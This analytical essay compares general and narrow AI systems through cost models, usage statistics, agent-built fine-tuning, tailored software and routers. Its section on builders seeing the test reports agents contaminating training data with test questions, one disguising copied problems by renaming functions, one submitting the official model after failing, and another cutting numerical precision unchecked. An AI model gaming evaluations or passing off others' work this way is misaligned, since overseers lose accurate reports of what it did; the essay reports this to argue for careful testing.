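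A modest difference in quality could have the same effect even if frictions stayed the same. If the general system made one extra mistake per hundred uses on every task, and each mistake cost $10, its total cost would rise from $109,000 to $654,000, above the $410,900 for building on demand at the original prices. The mixed plan would still be the cheapest, at $104,000.

### What the model leaves out

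The example assumes the general system can do all 50 tasks. If it could not do five of the small ones at all, the firm would need narrow systems for those. At the original prices, they would cost $40,100 instead of the $1,000 for general use, and the cost of relying on the general system wherever possible would rise from $109,000 to $148,100. Each failure would also bring back the delay that the general system was supposed to prevent.

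The model also has no separate term for training the general system, on the assumption that the developer recovers this cost through the price of two cents per use. That is reasonable for a firm that is one of many customers renting the system, but a firm that trained its own would need to add the whole cost. Under the original prices, it could justify spending at most $351,900 on training, the amount that having the general system saves compared with using narrow systems alone. If narrow systems were fast and cheap to build, it could justify only $5,400.

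Finally, the comparisons treat a dollar lost and a dollar gained as equally important. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows why this matters by comparing a model that costs more to train with one that costs more to run. If the costs per use are fixed, a user who cares only about the average result needs to know only the average volume of use, but the chance of saving money depends on the full distribution of volumes.

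Suppose the manager cannot tell large tasks from small ones when they arrive. In both versions of the example, a narrow system for a new task has a 10% chance of repaying its cost, and the average task has 109,000 uses. That average is well below the break-even volume when building is slow and expensive, so she should stay with the general system. When building is fast and cheap, the average is well above break-even, so she should build for every task. Nine systems in ten will lose $120 each, but the tenth will save $17,700. She might still reasonably keep the general system if she has to explain every failed project to her board.

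## How far future tasks are really unknown

In the thousand-task example, the manager had a list of possible tasks and a probability for each. A real manager may not know which familiar tasks will come up, when, or how often, and she may also face tasks that nobody has named yet. Only some of these unknowns are reasons to prefer a general system.

If she is unsure only about *which* familiar tasks will come up, she can list them all and cover them with a stock of narrow systems. Building all of those systems herself would be wasteful, but a supplier serving thousands of importers might do it profitably.

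If she knows a task will arrive but not when, she can prepare for it early. At the earlier prices and 8% interest, ordering the customs-form reader now is cheaper than waiting, unless the forms are more than about five years away or their format is likely to change before they arrive.

Not knowing *how often* a task will recur is a reason to pay per use. Both a general system and a narrow one that someone else has built and rents out allow this, so the general system has the advantage only if nobody rents out a suitable narrow one.

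No stock of systems can include one for a task that nobody has identified. Garfinkel's argument is strongest for such tasks, but the manager also has the least reason to be confident that a general system will handle them.

### What people ask of general systems

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly sorts samples of Claude's use into the tasks on O\*NET, a US government list of occupations and the work they involve. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, its consumer service. The most common, correcting errors in software, made up 6% of conversations, and the ten most common made up 24%. The remaining tasks averaged about one conversation in 4,000 each. Google reports a similarly long tail in its own AI products, with more than 4,000 work tasks and 300 household activities.

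The next edition of the index, by Anthropic (2026), used a sample of 1 million conversations from one week in February 2026. It covers both Claude.ai and the API, through which firms' own software calls the model. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes figures for OpenAI's ChatGPT based on 1 million messages a month from adults with individual accounts. OpenAI sorts the work-related messages into 165 broader activities.

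| Use | Share of the ten most common tasks, earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 24% (November 2025) | 19% (February 2026) |
| Claude through the API | 28% (August 2025) | 33% (February 2026) |
| ChatGPT for work, average of 74 countries | 56.0% (first quarter of 2025) | 51.1% (third quarter of 2026) |

The ChatGPT shares are higher partly because its categories are broader, so only the changes in shares can be compared. Consumers' requests have become more spread out, while requests from firms' software have become more concentrated.

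The fall in the top ten tasks' share on Claude.ai had little to do with new kinds of work. Programmers were moving to the API, coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations (partly because of school holidays), and new users brought more personal questions. Before that, the top ten's share had been rising slowly, from 21% in January 2025.

The shares of familiar tasks have changed far more than the list of tasks. Writing was the largest category in July 2024, at 34.1% of all ChatGPT messages, but had fallen to 21.4% by September 2026. A planner who relied on the first figure would have overestimated writing's share by more than half. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests. *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (Clubic, 2026) reports that correcting documents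 was still French users' most common work activity in late 2026, but that its share had fallen from 24.4% to 17.1%, while the share for creating graphics had more than doubled to 6.7%. Clubic warns that a share can fall while the number of requests rises, so these figures do not show that anyone needed less proofreading.

Chat records can also make AI use look more concentrated than it is. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did, and which of those they used AI for. The ten most common tasks made up 22% of AI use in the survey, compared with 46% to 61% in three sets of chat records. Software that classifies chats usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it groups work from many occupations under a few generic labels. For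 example, a lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist revising a paper are both classified under "Edit written materials or documents". That label was applied to more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations, though only 2.4% of workers have an occupation for which O\*NET lists that task.

The more useful figure for the importer depends on what one narrow system can do. If a single editing program could serve both the lawyer and the scientist, the generic label would be the right unit, and demand would be quite concentrated. If each needs a separate program, the survey describes demand better. Bick and colleagues also found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers use AI, so knowing someone's job doesn't reveal what they will want AI for.

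All these figures describe the tasks people bring to general systems, which are mostly tasks those systems can already do. If ChatGPT were very bad at customs forms, importers would soon stop asking it for help, and the task would almost disappear from the records even if they still badly needed it done. The records also omit work that firms already give to narrow systems, such as filtering spam. They are therefore a poor guide to the whole range of tasks a user might face, and they make a general system look better matched to demand than it is.

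### One user, one firm and a provider with millions

The totals can also be steady while each user's requests are unpredictable. If a small office sent 1,000 requests a year, each drawn at random from Claude.ai's mix of November 2025, about 240 would be for the ten most common tasks. The other 760 would cover roughly 670 different tasks out of some 3,000, and nobody could predict which ones. Real offices repeat more of their work from week to week, so this example exaggerates their uncertainty, but it shows why a provider's records cannot measure that uncertainty.

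Records that follow the same people are more informative. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026) reports that after six months on ChatGPT, users send about 50% more messages a day and try twice as many different tasks. The data come from a sample of 0.1% of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. A new user's tasks are therefore a poor guide to what the same person will want half a year later. But some of the additional tasks probably arise because the user has a general system and is finding out what it can do, and a manager with only a translation program might never have felt a need for them.

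Workers also use AI for tasks outside their own occupation. For *Work at the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI matched each work message to a task and compared that task with the sender's stated occupation. Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) reports that, of over 800,000 messages from US users, 61.5% were generic work such as emails and summaries, and 16.8% concerned a task from another occupation. That 16.8% is 43.5% of the messages that belonged to any particular occupation. Among users who sent a typical number of messages, tasks from other occupations were slightly more common in teams of two to five people (18.9%) than in those of more than 100 (16.3%), perhaps because small firms have fewer specialists such as accountants.

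A task can be outside someone's job description and still be easy to foresee. Calculating financial data and fixing computer problems were each among the three most requested tasks in all seven of the other occupational groups. A supplier could prepare narrow systems for both, though it is harder to predict how often any one worker will need them. OpenAI's follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), found that some tasks from outside a person's job description become a regular part of their work, and that some are more likely to than others.

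A firm with a settled process knows much more about its future tasks. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps) mostly repeat a few specialised tasks with little variation. An agent's developer writes long prompts to confine a general model to a small part of what it can do. The developer has already chosen the tasks in such a workflow, and the agent's log records how often each one recurs.

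The API figures fit this account, since firms' automated requests are more concentrated than consumers' and have become more so. The figures probably understate how predictable a single firm's tasks are. If fifty firms each automate one different task, their combined traffic looks varied, even though each firm knows its task in advance. Anthropic also notes that its programming agent splits a job into many small calls, which then count as different tasks. But a single task label can also cover varied work. One in ten API records in November 2025 concerned correcting software errors, and two errors may have little in common.

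Many firms that use AI appear to use it for only a few things. According to TechInformed, researchers using a 2026 US Census Bureau survey found that 57% of firms with AI in at least one business function used it in only one to three. Of those that used generative AI for workers' tasks, nearly 65% limited it to one to three types of task. The survey records only current use, so these firms may still be unsure what they will want next year. But a firm that wants AI only for its invoices gains nothing from a system that can also do other work.

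Providers can predict demand better than anyone else. Each importer in the earlier example has a 5% chance of needing a Vietnamese customs-form reader next year. If a provider has a million such customers and their needs are independent, about 50,000 will need the reader, and the number will almost certainly fall between 49,000 and 51,000. The provider can therefore build it in advance for $5,000, at a cost of about ten cents for each customer who uses it.

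The timing of requests also becomes regular across many users. Anthropic (2026) reports in its June edition that recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at six in the evening as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions made up eight times the share of conversations that they did on an average day in May. A provider can plan for these peaks without knowing which customers will ask about tax returns.

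Pooling also changes which tasks justify a narrow system. An average task outside Claude.ai's top ten, at one conversation in 4,000, would come up two or three times a year in a firm that makes 10,000 requests a year. That is far fewer than even the 16,700 uses needed when building was fast and cheap. A provider would reach the original break-even volume of 444,000 uses after about 1.75 billion conversations. Exame puts ChatGPT's audience at 905 million people a week. If each had one conversation a week, and tasks came up in the same proportions as on Claude.ai, ChatGPT would reach that total in about two weeks.

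So a customer's ignorance of which familiar tasks will come up is a weaker reason for generality than it first appears. A provider can build narrow systems in advance, and the customer then only has to find the right one and switch to it. But pooled demand also helps to pay for general systems, as Broderick's point about cheap copies implied, so it doesn't decide between the two. Because of pooling, though, premise 1 matters most for tasks whose demand a supplier cannot pool, such as those peculiar to one firm.

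Pooling also fails when customers' needs arise together. Suppose only 1% of importers need the Vietnamese reader in nine years out of ten, but 41% need it in the tenth, when a trade dispute diverts shipments. The average is still 5%, but a provider with a million customers gets either 10,000 requests or 410,000 in a given year, and its demand is no easier to predict than if it had a hundred customers.

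### Tasks nobody has named

Anthropic's data can show demand shifting among familiar tasks, but not how much work is of a kind that nobody had thought of, because every task in it comes from O\*NET's existing list. When an office begins to check the work of its AI agents, for example, a classifier has to put those requests under an older heading, such as reviewing documents or correcting software. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, and the sample contained many fewer first appearances than the previous sample. These figures don't show that new kinds of work are rare, because a first appearance is only a listed task that is new to Claude's records.

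*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* discusses the argument from unknown unknowns, which holds that generality is valuable because nobody can know in advance every problem that will need solving, and a general system has the flexibility to respond. The essay raises two objections. The first is that this argument values generality only as a means to adaptability. That objection doesn't affect Garfinkel's argument, which is about cost and doesn't claim that generality is good in itself. The second is that generality may not bring adaptability. The essay gives the example of bacteria, which are the most adaptable living things we know but not the most general.

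The example of bacteria is a bigger problem for Garfinkel's argument than the essay suggests. A single bacterium is rather limited, but a population adapts by producing enormous numbers of variants and losing most of them. This looks a lot like building narrow systems on demand, and it works because each new bacterium takes so little time and material to make. The argument from unknown unknowns therefore supports whatever can adapt with the least time and material, which might be one flexible system or a fast way of making inflexible ones.

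The essay separates breadth from adaptability by comparing two systems. One has 1,000 specific skills but cannot transfer them, and the other has 100 skills but can extend them to slightly unfamiliar tasks. The essay concludes that the choice depends on whether the second system can build on each new task to reach even less familiar ones.

Let the 1,000 fixed skills cover every task that anyone has named, and let *u* be the share of future work that consists of unnamed tasks. The fixed system then does 1 − *u* of the work. The 100 skills directly cover a share *h* of the named work. By transfer, the flexible system also manages a share *t* of the remaining named work and a share *v* of the unnamed work. If every piece of work is equally valuable, the flexible system does more when

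*u* × *v* > (1 − *u*) × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *t*).

The left side is the unnamed work that only the flexible system can do, and the right side is the named work that it fails to do. Suppose its 100 skills cover 60% of the named work and it succeeds at 80% of all other work, named or unnamed. The flexible system then does more work overall if more than about 9% of future work is unnamed. That threshold falls to about 2% if its success rate on the other work is 95%, and rises to about 29% if the rate is 50%.

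These figures assume that an unnamed task is no harder to reach than a named one, which is generous to the general system. If unnamed tasks lie three steps from what the system knows, and each step succeeds 80% of the time, the system completes only 51% of them, and the threshold rises from 9% to about 14% of all work. At ten steps, it completes 11%, and the threshold rises to 43%. The essay is right that chaining matters, but a system that can take only a few steps may still be the better choice if most new tasks are close to old ones.

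Many future tasks are probably new combinations of familiar skills. The importer's first Vietnamese customs form would be new to her office, but checking it involves the familiar tasks of reading Vietnamese, comparing quantities and looking up tariff codes. The fixed system might have each of these skills and still fail because nobody built it to combine them for this purpose. A person could connect the parts by hand, though that would take some coordination.

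The model also counts a failure only as work left undone. A fixed system that has no entry for customs forms will probably reject one, whereas a flexible system may fill it in confidently and wrongly. If such mistakes do serious harm, the flexible system needs a higher success rate than these thresholds.

A system with 1,000 fixed skills is really a large collection of narrow systems sold as one product, so it isn't general in the sense used here. The objection about adaptability therefore bears more on which system to buy than on whether Garfinkel's argument is right. The manager should test a system on the last few tasks that nobody in her office expected, rather than count the tasks it already does well.

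## The cost and delay of building a narrow system

The first part of premise 2 is that creating a narrow system is slow or costly. This was an assumption in the cost model's main example, where a customs-form reader cost $5,000 to create and the importer lost another $2,500 while she waited. In the cheap, fast version, these figures fell to $200 and $50. Which version is more realistic depends on how the developer makes the system and whether the cost includes testing whether it works.

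### Training from scratch

A developer who starts from scratch has to collect data, choose the structure of a model, set its parameters at random and adjust them until the answers are good enough. For a system that reads customs forms, most of that effort would go into teaching the model to read.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A fairly small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would need about 10²² operations. An H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that AI developers often rent, might do 400 trillion useful operations a second, so the training would take about 7,000 GPU-hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) assumes a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour, at which the computing alone would cost roughly $20,000.

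Few users have a reason to pay to train a model from scratch, because other developers give pre-trained models away. Li and colleagues assume that most industrial users will do best to fine-tune one of these free models. Training from scratch still makes sense for tasks that need no general knowledge. For example, a program that predicts late deliveries from ten columns of shipping records can learn from those records in minutes on an ordinary computer.

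### Fine-tuning an existing model

To fine-tune a model, a developer collects examples of the task with correct answers, trains the model on them, tests it and usually tries again with different settings. In Li and colleagues' breakdown, the cost of data rises with the number of examples. The cost of training rises with the size of the model times the number of training steps, and the cost of use rises with the size of the model times the number of decisions it makes. In the break-even formula, engineering, data and training belong to *F*, and use is *n* × *c*. Choosing a larger model to get higher accuracy therefore raises both *F* and *c*.

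Accuracy also becomes more expensive as it improves. Suppose a model's error rate falls in proportion to the number of training examples raised to the power −0.3. Halving the error rate then takes about ten times as many examples, and halving it again takes about a hundred times the original number. If each labelled customs form costs $1, a model trained on 1,000 forms needs $1,000 of data, and halving its error rate twice raises the total to about $100,000.

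Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks done by US workers, such as reading X-rays, assuming a separate vision system for each task. They asked 3,778 experts how accurate the work has to be. If each firm has to build its own systems, automation is cost-effective for only about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks. Most of the savings come from systems that do part of a task and leave the hard cases to a person, because the last few points of accuracy are so expensive.

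The 11% comes from comparing narrow systems with employees, not with a general AI system. If a general system could do the same work for less than an employee, even fewer narrow systems would be worth building. But the share rises sharply when one supplier builds each system for the whole economy.

Labor accounts for much of the difference between cheap and expensive fine-tuning. In this cost model, the engineering team is a fixed cost, the same for an easy task as for a hard one. The narrow system for reading head-scan reports cost about $6 to create, a figure that did not include an engineering team. *SHINE* (2026) adds that fine-tuning is sensitive to the settings a developer chooses. Choosing them has been skilled work. The paper also notes that fine-tuning leaves a separate set of parameters to store for each task.

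### Generating an adapter from a description

Developers often leave the original model's parameters unchanged and train an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers that changes how the model behaves. In the most common design, LoRA, each adjustment is the product of two thin matrices. Adjusting a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix of parameters directly means training 16 million numbers, while LoRA can use a 4,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,000 matrix, which together contain only 64,000.

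An adapter normally still needs training examples. *Parametric Skills* (2026) describes a way to avoid them with a *hypernetwork*, a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network. The user writes a description of the skill. A text encoder turns it into a list of numbers, the hypernetwork turns that list into the matrices for each layer, and the software loads them into the base model. Each new skill takes one pass through the hypernetwork. According to *vSFT* (2026), hypernetworks can produce adapters for unseen tasks instantly, and users can store and edit the adapters as ordinary text.

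This method nearly eliminates the delay and cost of construction for each additional task. Developers must first train the hypernetwork, which in *Parametric Skills* takes general pre-training followed by three more stages, but this training serves all later adapters. They have also had to compromise on design. *LatentSkill* (2026) notes that an early hypernetwork, Text-to-LoRA, does not model how the layers it adjusts affect one another, and that a rival design becomes expensive as it covers more of the base model.

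An adapter does not shrink its base model, so if the importer adds one to the general system she already rents, she will pay about the same for each form as before, apart from what she saves by writing shorter prompts. In the cost model, the narrow system cost a tenth as much per use as the general one. To get savings like that from an adapter, she needs a small base model that can do the task well enough once adapted.

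The hypernetwork also builds the adapter from the description alone. Vietnamese documents use a full stop to separate thousands, so "1.500 kg" means one and a half tonnes. If the manager doesn't know this, she won't put it in her description, and she will have to test the adapter on real forms to learn whether it reads such numbers correctly.

### Agents that fine-tune models

AI agents can now take over much of the engineering team's work. Rank and colleagues tested how well they do it. They gave each agent a small open model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one test to prepare it for, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agent received no training data or starter code. It could choose any method, but it could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four models and seven tests made 28 combinations. An AI judge looked for cheating, and a run that broke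 the rules received the score of the untrained model.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B for a test of writing short Python functions. Before this training, Gemma failed all 20 sample problems. Claude gathered 203,178 training examples, but its first attempt at training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with 38% of the work done. Claude then cut the set to 20,000 examples and tracked down a missing file that had kept Gemma from loading, after which Gemma scored 28.7%. A final round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for using Claude.

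In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% with a few worked examples in their prompts. Only five of the 22 agent set-ups that Rank and colleagues compared scored above 18.1%, so most of the agents used hours of GPU time to get a result no better than adding examples to the prompt would have given.

Agents improved quickly after that. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports new scores on the same tests. The "official" models in the table are the same small models after their makers fine-tuned them for general use.

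| Test | Untrained | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Writing code | 12.8% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
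| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

This is close to a direct comparison of narrow and general systems of the same size. The narrow versions are better at calling functions, where a model must turn a request into a command in exactly the right format, but on average they are worse at everything else. The comparison is uneven because official fine-tuning takes thousands of GPU-hours and each agent had ten. But a user who needs a narrow system by tomorrow faces a similar limit, and for most of these tasks she would do better to download the general version.

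Rank and colleagues expected the first gains to come easily, because untrained models often fail by putting the answer in the wrong format, which a little fine-tuning corrects. Beating the official models probably requires harder methods, such as learning from a stronger model. The agents rarely tried them. Nearly all trained models on examples of good answers and kept adjusting that approach.

TrainExplorer, a group of cooperating agents, deals with this by choosing candidate methods from a library of over 300 research papers. It then changes one component at a time to isolate the effect of each change. It switched strategy in 37.5% of cases and scored 39.0%, while an ordinary agent with the same underlying model switched in 9.5% of cases and scored 31.7%. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes a simpler aid, which packages human experience of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation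 as tools for the agent. *TrainExplorer* reports that these tools raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0% to 26.9%. A developer has to build such aids only once and can then use them for every later task.

The agents' work is already cheap. GPU time costs up to about $30 for each combination of model and test. Rank and colleagues put the fees for Claude Opus 4.6 at $600 to $750 a run, or $21 to $27 per trained model if a run covers all 28 combinations. The total is then less than $60, well below the $200 in the cheap version of the cost model. The wait is less than half a day.

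Companies have begun to offer the building of narrow models as a service. Fastino Labs (2026) announced that its agent had produced one model for finance and one for healthcare, each in under ten hours and from a plain-language description. The finance model's score on questions about company reports rose from 15.86% to 59.23%. The vendor is reporting on its own product, and the agent started with a small base model, so the gain does not show that the result beats a leading general system. The agent's process is still instructive because it builds the test set before it starts training.

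### Software made to order

The most detailed cost figures for agent-built products come from ForgeSystem, in which agents write software for one specific need. He et al. used it to make programs that train or run AI models on particular chips. These programs are software components, not narrow AI models, and running a language model on one does not make the model less general. Their costs bear on premise 2 only by analogy, as evidence of what it costs to have agents tailor a complicated technical product.

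ForgeSystem starts a project only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected total cost, with both measured in the same unit, such as spending on computing for the same work at the same quality. A new product may have to beat an earlier tailored version. If half of all attempts succeed and each costs $177, a successful attempt must bring a benefit of more than $354.

He and colleagues tried the system in three settings.

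- **Training frameworks**, the software that trains a model. For seven combinations of model and chip, the agents' versions made between 1.047 and 1.332 times as much use of the chips' computing power as the general frameworks did. In the three combinations that He and colleagues followed through long training runs, the resulting models scored within one point of the originals on average.
- **Decoding megakernels**, large single programs that make a language model produce text on a GPU. Across 13 configurations, they were on average 1.21 times as fast as SGLang, a general program for the same purpose, when He and colleagues timed the decoding step alone. In a working service, which also spends time on other steps, the average speedup was 1.11.
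- **Individual kernels**, small programs for single operations. They equalled or beat expert-written libraries in 18 of 22 configurations, but the average speedup was only 1.016. Experts had already tuned those libraries closely, which left little to gain.

The median megakernel took 47 rounds of work, 14.7 agent-hours and $177. The cheapest cost $77 and the most expensive $414.

A program that runs 1.11 times as fast needs about 90% of the original GPU time. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it saves just under 20 cents for every hour the general program would have taken, so it repays $177 after about 890 of those hours, or 37 days on one GPU. He and colleagues do not say whether the $177 includes GPU time for experiments or any human work. If an engineer also spent ten hours at $100 an hour, payback would take about 5,900 hours, which is eight months on one GPU but two and a half days for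 a company doing the same work on a hundred.

Finished products can also make later ones easier to build. When the agents started again from one of their own accepted kernels, they made it 9.9% faster, and a further attempt added 4.2%. An archive of such products helps the builder with tasks that resemble old ones. It helps much less with tasks unlike anything in the archive, which is where Garfinkel's argument is strongest.

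### Specifying and testing

After spending sixty dollars and ten hours, the importer has a customs-form reader that may not work. To find out, somebody has to decide what counts as a correct reading, collect forms, work out the right answers and compare them with the system's. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) stress in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that this takes real work, because the test tasks have to reflect expert knowledge, the scoring has to be reliable, and the results have to support the claims people make from them.

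Even specialists make mistakes when specifying tasks and checking solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the repair of a well-known test in which models fix errors in real software. Some of the original checks rejected correct solutions, and many task descriptions could be read in several ways when the checks accepted only one. OpenAI had three expert engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which works out to about ten reviews for every problem kept.

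How much testing a system needs depends on how reliable it has to be, not on what it cost to build. If the form reader makes no mistakes on 300 typical forms, the manager can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 forms without a mistake. He and colleagues checked their megakernels on 200 mathematics questions and found that accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, or three questions. Two hundred questions are enough to rule out a badly broken program but too few to detect a rare fault.

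For a new task, the test forms may not exist yet. The manager will have her 300 by lunchtime if 1,000 arrive each day, but if only ten do, she will wait a month however fast the agent works.

Suppose $3,000 of the original $5,000 was for construction and $2,000 was for testing. The testing money would pay two clerks $20 an hour to spend ten minutes each on 300 forms. Agents cut the construction cost to $60, and the shorter wait costs $500 instead of $2,500. Testing still costs $2,000, and selection and switching still cost $500. The break-even volume falls from 444,000 uses to 170,000, which is still well above the roughly 16,700 in the cheap, fast version of the example.

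This overstates the disadvantage of the narrow system, because a careful manager would also test the general one before trusting it with customs forms. If she needs the same 300 forms to test either system, the $2,000 applies to both, and the break-even volume falls to about 59,000. She can skip those tests only if the general system has already proved itself on similar work. He and colleagues point out that wide use of a general product produces evidence of its quality that a product made for one customer cannot match. But if a million satisfied users wanted help with emails, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the product can handle Vietnamese customs forms.

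### When the builder can see the test

Automated builders are another reason to test carefully. Rank and colleagues found 23 cases, across five agents, in which the agent had contaminated its training data with test material. Some agents loaded the test questions directly. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in March, did this most often, with 12 cases of contamination in 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to fine-tune its model, then submitted the official version instead.

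A customs-form reader that had memorised the manager's 300 test forms would pass her test and fail on the next shipment. She therefore has to keep the test forms away from the agent and collect new ones if they leak. She also needs enough separate examples for the agent to learn from.

Clear requirements can make construction better as well as safer. When He and colleagues removed ForgeSystem's checks and work process, the agent lowered the numerical precision of the training software to gain speed, without showing that the trained model would be as good. When they kept the process but removed the explicit requirement on training quality, the agent was too cautious. It limited itself to reproducing the original calculations bit for bit and used only about 37% of the chip's computing power, compared with 46.1% when it was told which changes were acceptable.

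### Tasks that are cheap to check

Checking a narrow system takes almost as little effort as building it when a computer can tell a right answer from a wrong one. This is easiest if a slower, trusted system already does the same job. In Bespoke OLAP, described by He and colleagues, agents write a database program for one fixed set of queries. The agents compare its answers with those of DuckDB, a general database program, so no person has to work out the right answers. They undo any change that introduces an error. On two standard sets of queries, the tailored programs ran 11 and 45 times as fast as DuckDB.

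In Sol, another project that He and colleagues describe, agents speed up video generation, but people have to watch the videos to judge whether the quality has suffered. Much office work is divided in the same way. Software can confirm that the quantities on an invoice add up to its total, but people have to judge whether a reply to an angry customer was tactful.

The training tests only partly fit this pattern. Agents did best at calling functions, which a program can score exactly, and trailed the official models by a wide margin in creative writing, which needs a judge. But automatic scoring isn't enough, because the agent must still find a way to succeed. In competition mathematics, where a program can also check the answers, the agents scored barely a third as much as the official models.

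He and his colleagues concede that making AI models cheaper to use does not make a finished product proportionally cheaper, because experiments, verification, integration and human work may remain expensive. They expect this problem to be worst where no reliable standard of quality exists.

### Keeping a narrow system working

Li and colleagues count maintenance as part of the cost of an AI system, including monitoring the system's performance, adding new data, retraining it and dealing with *drift*, the gradual change in the work that makes old training less relevant. If Vietnam redesigns its customs form, an agent can retrain the form reader overnight for another $60, but someone still has to notice the change and supply correct answers for the new version.

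On small tasks, even light maintenance can use up the savings from a narrow system. In the thousand-task example, a narrow system for a task with 10,000 uses saved $180 in running costs, which pays for nine hours of a clerk's time, or 45 minutes a month for a year. If a firm had 45 such systems and each needed that much maintenance, the work would take almost 34 hours a month.

General systems also need upkeep. When a provider replaces its model, the importer should repeat her tests on every task that depends on it, whereas a narrow system that she runs herself changes only when she changes it. Narrow systems need the least upkeep when their tasks stay the same for years and have automatic tests. Software made for one type of chip may need none until the chip becomes obsolete, when most of the investment in the software is lost.

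He and colleagues suggest that buyers could rely less on checking each product and more on the reputation or certification of the system that produced it, much as patients trust a licensed hospital without assessing every treatment. This would spread the work of checking over many products. It would work best with a builder whose results are consistent, but the agents in Rank and colleagues' tests were far from consistent. The models that Claude Opus 4.6 built averaged 75.9% at calling functions, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs. A buyer who knew only that average could easily receive a model that scored below 60%, so for now the buyer would still have to test it.

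## The cost of finding, switching between and coordinating narrow systems

Suppose a supplier has already built a good Vietnamese customs-form reader and sells it for $50. The importer's manager still has to learn that it exists, check that it suits her forms, connect it to the firm's files, and move her records and instructions over. Later, she has to notice if the forms change so much that she needs a different reader. In the cost model, this work cost $500, a small part of the cost of a custom system but ten times the price of the ready-made reader.

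She can test all forty form readers on the market with the same 300 labelled forms, but comparing so many makes the best one look more accurate than it is. If every reader gets 3% of forms wrong, the best one will typically make only three mistakes in 300 by chance, an apparent error rate of 1%. She would need to test it on fresh forms to estimate its true rate.

Rankings of AI systems can also be unstable. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, put 294 questions to 14 language models twice with identical settings, and 5.37% of the results changed between right and wrong. Five different models came first, depending on the language and on how Lee counted correct answers. But the leaders' scores were close, so choosing the runner-up would have made little difference. A greater risk for the manager is choosing a form-reading system that fails on a kind of form missing from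 her test.

Gradual changes in a task can be hard to notice. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares models trained on earlier user prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. The earlier models gave the worse answer more often as more months passed between training and testing. A system that reads forms could get worse in the same way, so someone has to keep checking a sample of its work.

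### How a router chooses

A *router* is a component that assigns each request to one of several systems. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides most routers into a predictor and a selector.

1. Before the router goes into use, its developer runs every candidate system on thousands of sample requests and marks the answers.
2. The predictor learns from those marks. In the simplest design, it finds the past requests most similar to a new one and looks up which systems got them right.
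3. For each new request, the predictor estimates every system's chance of success. The router also estimates each system's cost, from the length of the request and the usual length of that system's answers.
4. The selector sends the request to the system with the highest score, where

score = *λ* × chance of success − (1 − *λ*) × cost.

Cost and *λ* both range from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets how much accuracy matters compared with cost. The formula comes from *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), whose predictor uses the internal activity of an open model as it reads the request, before it writes anything. Running the predictor added only 0.76% to the bill in a test with leading models. The larger cost is in the first step, because a router cannot use a new narrow system well until someone has tested it.

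At the cost model's prices, a router saves 1.8 cents on each form it sends to the narrow system, but each unsuitable form it sends there leads to a mistake that the general system would have avoided. If a mistake costs ten cents, the router saves money as long as fewer than 18% of the forms it sends to the narrow system are unsuitable. If a mistake costs $10, the limit is 0.18%, or about one form in 550. A router can stay below that limit by sending every doubtful form to the general system, but it then loses the savings on many forms that the narrow system would have read correctly.

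### What routers achieve

Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model and with a *perfect router*, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. The share of the possible gain that a router achieves is its lead over the best single model divided by the perfect router's lead over that same model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 33 models on 21 sets of questions for *LLMRouterBench* (2026), so that others could compare routers on equal terms. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores for the 20 small models in that collection. In *SeLMRoute* (2026), Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis tested a newer router on the same 20 models.

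| Test | Models | Best single model | Best router | Perfect router | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney and colleagues, leading models | 11 | 65.4% | 76.3% | 89.3% | 46% |
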